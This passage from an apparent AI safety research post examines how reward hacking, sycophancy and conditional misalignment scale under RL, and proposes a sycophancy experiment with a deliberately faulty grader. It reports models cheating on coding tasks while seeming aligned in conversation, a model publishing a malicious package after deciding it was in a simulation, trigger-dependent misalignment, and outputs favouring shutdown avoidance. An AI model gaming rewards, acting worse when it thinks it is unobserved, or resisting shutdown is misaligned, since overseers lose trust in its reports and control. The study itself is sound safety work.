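Each view could also be right at a different amount of RL. A little RL might strengthen an existing character, while much more builds strategies that override it. The amount would then matter a great deal at the transition, and a miniature that stops before that point would reveal little about a large model that has passed it. Marks and colleagues say that their model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This informal impression doesn't show where a transition would occur.

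### Dispositions that depend on the situation

Betley's post proposes a reason the same model can seem well behaved in conversation but cheat badly on difficult coding tasks. Rewarding a hack teaches the model a general lesson, that hacking is fine, and a conditional one, that hacking is fine in situations like this. Other training environments cancel much of the general lesson but leave part of the conditional one in place. With enough RL, the model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward in the current context.

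Suppose a model starts out cheating 1% of the time in every situation. Each round of RL on hackable coding tasks adds 0.1 to the log-odds of cheating everywhere and another 0.1 on coding tasks only. After each round, training on other tasks removes the general increase. After 100 rounds, the model cheats on 99.6% of coding tasks but still only 1% of the time elsewhere. A test based on ordinary conversation would show no effect, however much RL the model received.

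Fine-tuning experiments show similar patterns. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. Corrective fine-tuning and innocent explanations for the bad behaviour also made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when prompts resembled the original training.

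Betley suggests that RL might also teach a model convenient beliefs. His example is Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package during a test with access to the real internet. The model noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. If RL environments give rewards for hacking and never penalise a hack for being real, a model that believes everything is a simulation will tend to earn more reward.

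He also thinks misalignment can amplify itself. Rewards for slightly bad behaviour may make worse behaviour in similar situations more likely, until the model samples a serious hack that it would never have tried at first. This is another way a disposition could emerge suddenly after a long period without visible change.

The post contains no new experiments, and Betley says his account is far from proven. The results from Jagadeesh and colleagues only partly fit it. Training on health conversations had a large effect on behaviour in coding, an unrelated subject, raising the score for avoiding hacks on impossible tasks from 0.136 to 0.400. But the same model scored 0.983 on general alignment questions, so its good behaviour still depended heavily on the situation.

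The mixture of environments is therefore part of the amount of training that a miniature has to match. If the large run has many environments that penalise cheating and the miniature has only one hackable task, nothing in the miniature counteracts the general lesson the model learns from hacking. The small model could become misaligned everywhere, while the large model is misaligned only on certain tasks. A small model may also be worse at telling situations apart, which would make its misalignment more likely to spread across tasks.

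### What each rule can track

The ratio rule is the most vulnerable to these problems because it adds up compute from every environment. A researcher could match the ratio separately for each kind of task and reward, so that hackable coding, honest coding and conversation each get the right share. Even then, a short run might not contain enough of the episodes that shape a particular disposition.

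Matching gradient steps has a similar weakness. It is also less reliable when a disposition appears suddenly, because models with different base rates reach that point at different times. Matching steps would work better for a disposition that changes gradually from a similar starting rate in both models, as evaluation awareness might.

The data rule should count the episodes in which the disposition affects the reward, not all episodes in the run. Episodes that reward the opposite behaviour can cancel the effect, so they need a separate count.

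KL divergence could pick up some differences that the other quantities miss, such as whether the user asked for the insecure code. But it doesn't show which way the behaviour moved. If a model starts out honest half the time, making it honest 90% of the time gives the same KL as making it honest 10% of the time, 0.37 nats. The KL rule therefore needs a direct test of the direction of change. It also needs a separate measurement for each situation of interest, because an average can hide a large change in a few situations.

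Saturation can make a poor rule look good. If both models end up cheating on 99% of hackable tasks, they will agree after 2,000 steps, after 128,000 steps and at almost any compute ratio above some minimum. To test the rules, a researcher has to compare the models while the disposition is still changing.

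## An experiment that could decide between the four quantities

Researchers could test the four rules by training models of several sizes in the same RL environment, measuring one disposition at many checkpoints, and plotting the change in that disposition against each quantity. If a quantity is an invariant, the curves for all model sizes will coincide when plotted against it.

Sycophancy would suit this test, because even a very small model can agree with a false statement. Suppose a user asks an easy question and suggests an answer, which is sometimes wrong. A faulty grader passes every answer that agrees with the user, but only 80% of the correct answers that contradict the user. Agreeing with a false suggestion therefore earns 0.2 more on average than correcting it. Models of every size can nearly always answer the questions correctly, which keeps this gap the same at all sizes.

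The researcher should measure the model's disposition toward sycophancy by how often it endorses a false suggestion on subjects outside its RL training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also defines sycophancy on prompts that convey a false belief, whether the user states it outright or implies it through tone. The researcher should count only questions that the model answers correctly without a suggestion, so that a wrong answer reflects a tendency to agree rather than ignorance.

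Four sizes (100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters) and three pretraining lengths (10, 30 and 100 billion tokens) would give twelve base models. Taking all three lengths from one long run per size can mislead, as *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found. *EvoLM* compared a model pretrained on 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at the same point in a 160-billion-token run. After the same SFT, the first solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a maths benchmark within 16 attempts, and the second only 9.4%. The learning rate normally falls towards the end of pretraining, and the checkpoint was taken before that phase.

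Shen and colleagues dealt with this in their maths experiment by branching off from the main run at each chosen point and lowering the learning rate over 5 billion further tokens. In the experiment proposed here, if each branch were a tenth as long as the pretraining before it, the branches would add only about 4% to the pretraining compute. Each model would then need a little SFT to learn the question format before RL.

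### How closely the curves should match

There is a precedent in pretraining. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that loss curves from models of different sizes are nearly identical after rescaling. According to *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), the curves also match for language models trained with µP if three things stay fixed across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the span of past updates that AdamW effectively averages over. Fixing one quantity was therefore not enough, even for pretraining loss.

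*Abra* (2026), which reports the same effect in image-generating models, gives a useful standard. The curves for different sizes should differ by less than the curves for one model trained with different random seeds. A disposition that varies a lot between seeds would pass this test too easily, so it would be better to divide the spread between sizes by the spread between seeds and compare this ratio for all four candidate quantities.

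The pretraining studies also rescale each curve to make the endpoints match. If the rescaled curves then coincide, this shows only that they have the same shape. To predict how sycophantic a large model will become, a researcher needs the unscaled curves to coincide. If only the rescaled curves do, the quantity indicates how far learning has progressed but not how large the final change will be.

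The researcher should also fit a single curve to the three smaller sizes and use it to predict the 3-billion-parameter model's results. Leaving out the largest size is the most relevant check and the hardest. In the chess experiments, the prediction error roughly tripled when the largest size was left out.

Dispositions don't always change in one direction during RL. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model, for outputs that favour means useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Of 76 tasks, 22 produced such outputs at step 200 but not at the end of SFT, for a net rise of 16. By the end of RL, the level was below where it started (p = 0.009). Two models compared at a single point could therefore seem to have changed in opposite directions, even if they followed the same curve. But a peak makes the test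 easier, because the right quantity to hold fixed would have the same value at the peak for every model size.

### Separating quantities that rise together

In the standard run, each model takes 1,000 gradient steps. Each step uses 1,024 episodes of about 250 tokens, for a total of about 256 million RL tokens per model. Compute, steps and data all rise together during the run, so other runs are needed to separate their effects.

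| What varies | Values | Compute ratio | Gradient steps | RL data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 256, 1,024 or 4,096 episodes | Same | 4,000, 1,000 or 250 | Same |
| Learning rate | A third, standard or triple | Same | Same | Same |
| KL penalty | None, weak or strong | Same | Same | Same |
| Pretraining length | 10, 30 or 100 billion tokens | 4.3%, 1.4% or 0.43% | Same | Same |
| Model size | 100 million to 3 billion parameters | Same | Same | Same |

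KL divergence has no column because the researcher can only measure it during each run. Every run should include a reference model, even with the KL penalty at zero, to keep compute equal.

The batch-size runs need two versions, one with a constant learning rate and one where the learning rate scales with the square root of the batch size. With only the constant-rate version, the data rule could fail because the learning rate was too low for the large batches.

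In the last row, the ratio, step and data rules all predict that models of different sizes will change by the same amount. If the largest model changes much more than the smallest, all three rules are wrong.

These rules make different predictions when the smaller model also has less pretraining, as a miniature usually does. If a small model has 100 million parameters and 10 billion pretraining tokens, and a large one has ten times as much of both, the ratio rule predicts that the small model at step 100 will match the large one at step 1,000. The step and data rules predict that they will match at the same step. The researcher therefore needs early measurements, for instance at 20 checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between steps 10 and 1,000.

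### What it would cost

At 6N FLOPs per token, pretraining takes about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOPs, including the branches. RL with a reference model takes 10N FLOPs per token, so one standard run at each of the four sizes takes 1.1 × 10^19 FLOPs in total. The table implies nine RL settings: the standard one, four with different batch sizes, two with different learning rates and two with a penalty. Running all nine at four sizes, with three pretraining lengths and five seeds, takes 540 runs and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPs.

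The total is about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example. Testing 2,000 answers for sycophancy at each of 20 checkpoints takes less than 1% as much compute as the RL.

RL takes more GPU time in practice than its FLOP count suggests. At 4 × 10^14 FLOPs per second, the whole experiment would take one GPU about 3,000 hours. But at the speed of the 50-million-parameter chess model, a million episodes take about 40 GPU-hours, so 540 runs would take more than 20,000 GPU-hours. The models here are larger, so they could take even longer.

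A smaller version would use all nine settings on four of the base models and only the standard setting on the other eight. The four could be the three models with 100 pretraining tokens per parameter, plus the longest-trained 3-billion-parameter model. This would reduce the runs from 540 to 220.

### Results that would rule a candidate out

The experiment gives the same RL to two models of the same size, one pretrained on 10 billion tokens and the other on 100 billion. The ratio rule fails if both models change by the same amount, or if the one with more pretraining changes faster, as happened with skill at chess.

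The step rule fails if 250 large batches change the disposition as much as 4,000 small ones. The data rule fails if the change instead depends on the number of steps, even after the learning rate is adjusted for batch size.

The runs that vary the learning rate and penalty mainly test the KL rule, which is supposed to correct for differences in those settings. The rule fails if models that reach the same KL with different settings differ in sycophancy by more than models that differ only in their random seed. A difference in sycophancy between models of different sizes at the same KL would be a more serious problem for miniatures.

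None of the quantities works alone if each fails one of these tests and a combination predicts the largest model clearly better. For example, when plotted against KL, the curves might coincide only for models with similar base rates. With only four sizes, a formula with several adjustable constants could fit them all by chance, so a combination should count as better only if it predicts the left-out size better. A simple check is to add model size to a formula that already includes a candidate. If size still improves the prediction of sycophancy, that candidate isn't an invariant.

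The experiment would still be useful if every candidate failed, because the researcher could rank the nine settings by how sycophantic they make the smallest model and check whether the ranking holds for the largest. Results from a single environment can refute a candidate invariant, but one that passes would also need testing on other dispositions.

### Base rates and a fifth candidate

The models will probably differ in sycophancy before RL, and this alone could separate their curves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) proposes an equation that takes the base rate into account. Let p be the share of answers that show a behaviour and L its log-odds. Then

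dL/dt ≈ 2cgp(1 − p).

Time t is measured in batches. The selective advantage g is the behaviour's reward minus that of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of answers. The constant c depends on the training recipe, and the developers fit it once, on a completed run. They estimate p and g before RL from a few dozen groups of scored answers.

The equation has the same form as the earlier one for basic policy-gradient updates, rewritten in log-odds. Reflection AI used it to predict whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour, and reports that the predictions were correct. The habits it then tried to suppress were mild, such as unnecessary formatting. A related equation, which covers rewards rather than dispositions, predicted the gains in 318 post-training runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method based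 on success within several attempts.

The sycophancy experiment could include this prediction as a fifth candidate. Fitting c separately at each model size would be especially informative. If c stays the same, a researcher could use the number of steps after correcting for the base rate and the reward. If c changes with size, they would need a completed run of the large model to predict its behaviour.

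*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) is less encouraging. It tracked unintended habits that Tülu 3 models of several sizes had learned in SFT. DPO and RL later strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't find a simple way to predict which. They didn't use each habit's advantage under the reward to predict this, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Other differences that could mislead

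A small model may be unable to show the disposition at all. The researcher can check this by instructing each model to agree with the user, and should leave out of the fit any size that can't. The problem would be much bigger if the experiment used faulty tests in maths or coding. In *EvoLM*, one 1-billion-parameter model with no extra pretraining on maths solved only 6% of grade-school maths problems after SFT.

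The model's success rate on the RL task also matters, and stronger models don't always gain more from RL. Zhang and colleagues found that RL helped most when pretraining had given the model limited exposure to hard problems, and added little when pretraining had covered them well. With limited exposure, success within 128 attempts on still harder problems rose by more than 22 percentage points. The easy questions in this experiment avoid most of this difficulty, but an experiment with realistic tasks would have to match success rates or include them in the analysis.

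Answer length can change suddenly. When Qi and colleagues used 350,000 or more RL examples, the model's answers became so long that they often overran its context window, and performance dropped sharply. Runs with many passes over 100,000 examples did not show this drop. The researcher should cap answer length and report KL both per answer and per token. To separate the effect of episodes from that of tokens, the researcher would also need runs in which they ask for longer answers.

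KL also depends heavily on the prompts used to measure it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured the reverse KL between 1.5-billion-parameter models before and after training, with separate prompts for ethics, toxicity and robustness. The values ranged from single digits to hundreds. A researcher who tried many sets of prompts could probably find one that made the curves coincide, so the researcher has to choose the prompts before seeing the results.

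Measuring KL on the sycophancy test itself would give the KL rule an unfair advantage, because a change in how often the model agrees is part of the KL. Measuring it on the training prompts would still give the rule some advantage, since those prompts also contain false suggestions. A good control would be to plot sycophancy on the new subjects against sycophancy on the training prompts. If sycophancy on the training prompts predicts the change on the new subjects as well as KL does, KL adds nothing to the prediction.

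The random seed can affect results more than any of the planned differences, especially in lightly pretrained models. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, ran RL on a 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Two seeds had almost identical training rewards, but one greatly improved the model's score on new maths problems and the other hardly did. According to a companion post of the same name (2026), the researchers ran four seeds for the early checkpoints and reported the best. Reporting only the best is reasonable for showing what RL can achieve, but the sycophancy experiment would have to report every seed. The instability disappeared by 10 billion tokens, the shortest pretraining length proposed here, though a disposition such as sycophancy might vary between seeds for longer.

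### What existing models allow

Qi and colleagues have already trained over 100 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and released them with their training data. They varied the amount of general pretraining (up to 320 billion tokens), of further pretraining on maths, of SFT and of RL. The table shows the effect of RL on the share of maths problems solved in one attempt.

| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points |
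|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 |

Each of these models also had 50 billion tokens of further pretraining, mostly on maths. Total pretraining therefore rises from 130 to 370 billion tokens between the first row and the third, and the compute ratio falls by almost two thirds. The gain from RL doesn't shrink, which counts against the ratio rule for skill at maths.

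The comparison between sizes is harder to interpret because model size, batch size and learning rate all changed together. The larger model used half the learning rate and batches twice as big, so it took half as many steps to go through the same data. Its gains were still similar, which would favour the data rule over the step rule if nothing else had changed.

Qi and colleagues measured accuracy on maths and other reasoning tasks, and list safety alignment among the subjects they left unexplored. Their models are public, so anyone could measure sycophancy before and after RL, and the KL divergence between the model before RL and the model after it. The suite includes separate RL runs of 1 to 32 passes over the same examples, which would give a rough curve of sycophancy against KL.

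Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised the success rate on grade-school maths from about 2% to 18% with a favourable seed. On harder problems, a 4-billion-parameter model gained no more from RL than the smaller one, but adding 10 billion maths-heavy tokens to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. The content of the pretraining data therefore mattered more than model size, and none of the four quantities measures that content.

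Their checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the warning about unfinished pretraining applies here. They trained every model until it stopped improving, which suits their question but leaves mostly endpoints to compare. They tested general skills as well as maths, but not dispositions.

One of their experiments does resemble the coinciding-curves test. They trained the same model with 5 or 64 answers per problem and plotted accuracy against total FLOPs and against the number of problems seen, which is proportional to the number of steps here. Runs with 64 answers learned faster per step, and runs with 5 learned faster per FLOP at first, so the curves didn't coincide on either axis until both runs levelled off. Neither steps nor compute was an invariant for maths skill, even within one model size.

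No published study seems to have compared several of the four quantities on a disposition across model sizes. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) comes closest. It tracks several alignment-related behaviours over intermediate checkpoints and tests whether a KL penalty reduces the changes SFT causes. In its experiments, SFT mainly affected safety and how well users can control the model, while RL on tasks with checkable answers left most of the original behaviour intact.

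That last finding limits what researchers can learn from the released *EvoLM* models, because the models' RL rewarded only correct maths and may hardly have changed their dispositions. The base models would be more useful as starting points for new RL with the faulty grader. A researcher could then skip pretraining, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the FLOPs in the full experiment.
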